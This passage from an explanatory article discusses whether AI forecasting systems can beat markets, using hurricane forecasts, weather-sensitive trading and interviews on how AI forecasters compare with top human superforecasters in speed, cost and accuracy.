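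So professional hurricane forecasters were well short of the limit of what anyone could predict. This is only indirect evidence about politics or share prices, because storms follow fixed physical laws and do not react to forecasts.

In the wheat example, a trader who could predict the weather report a day early would gain 40 cents a contract. That extra day could also be valuable in trading natural gas, which storms can make scarce, or the shares of insurance companies.

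This advantage depends on keeping the forecast private. The Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and publishes its own forecasts, so traders can already use much of the improvement. In an efficient market, the prices of weather-sensitive assets would reflect that improvement within minutes. Testing whether they do requires checking whether the model's forecasts still predict price changes after traders have had time to read them, not just whether the forecasts are accurate.

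### How far today's systems are from a superhuman predictor

The best AI forecasters differ from the best people mainly in speed and cost. De Neufville writes that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. This speed lets an AI's owner search hundreds of small markets for mistakes, much as the AI analyst profited by processing simple data consistently. Speed doesn't provide the much greater accuracy that a superhuman predictor would have.

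Experts told Alexander that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Traders face such questions whenever their profit depends on how a price will respond to an event.

The strongest trading system may not be in any public test, since its owner would have good reason to keep it secret. One founder told Alexander that his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander believed him but accepted that it could be luck. A private system far above human level would be hard to hide for long if its owner traded on a large scale, because the profits would have to come from other investors.
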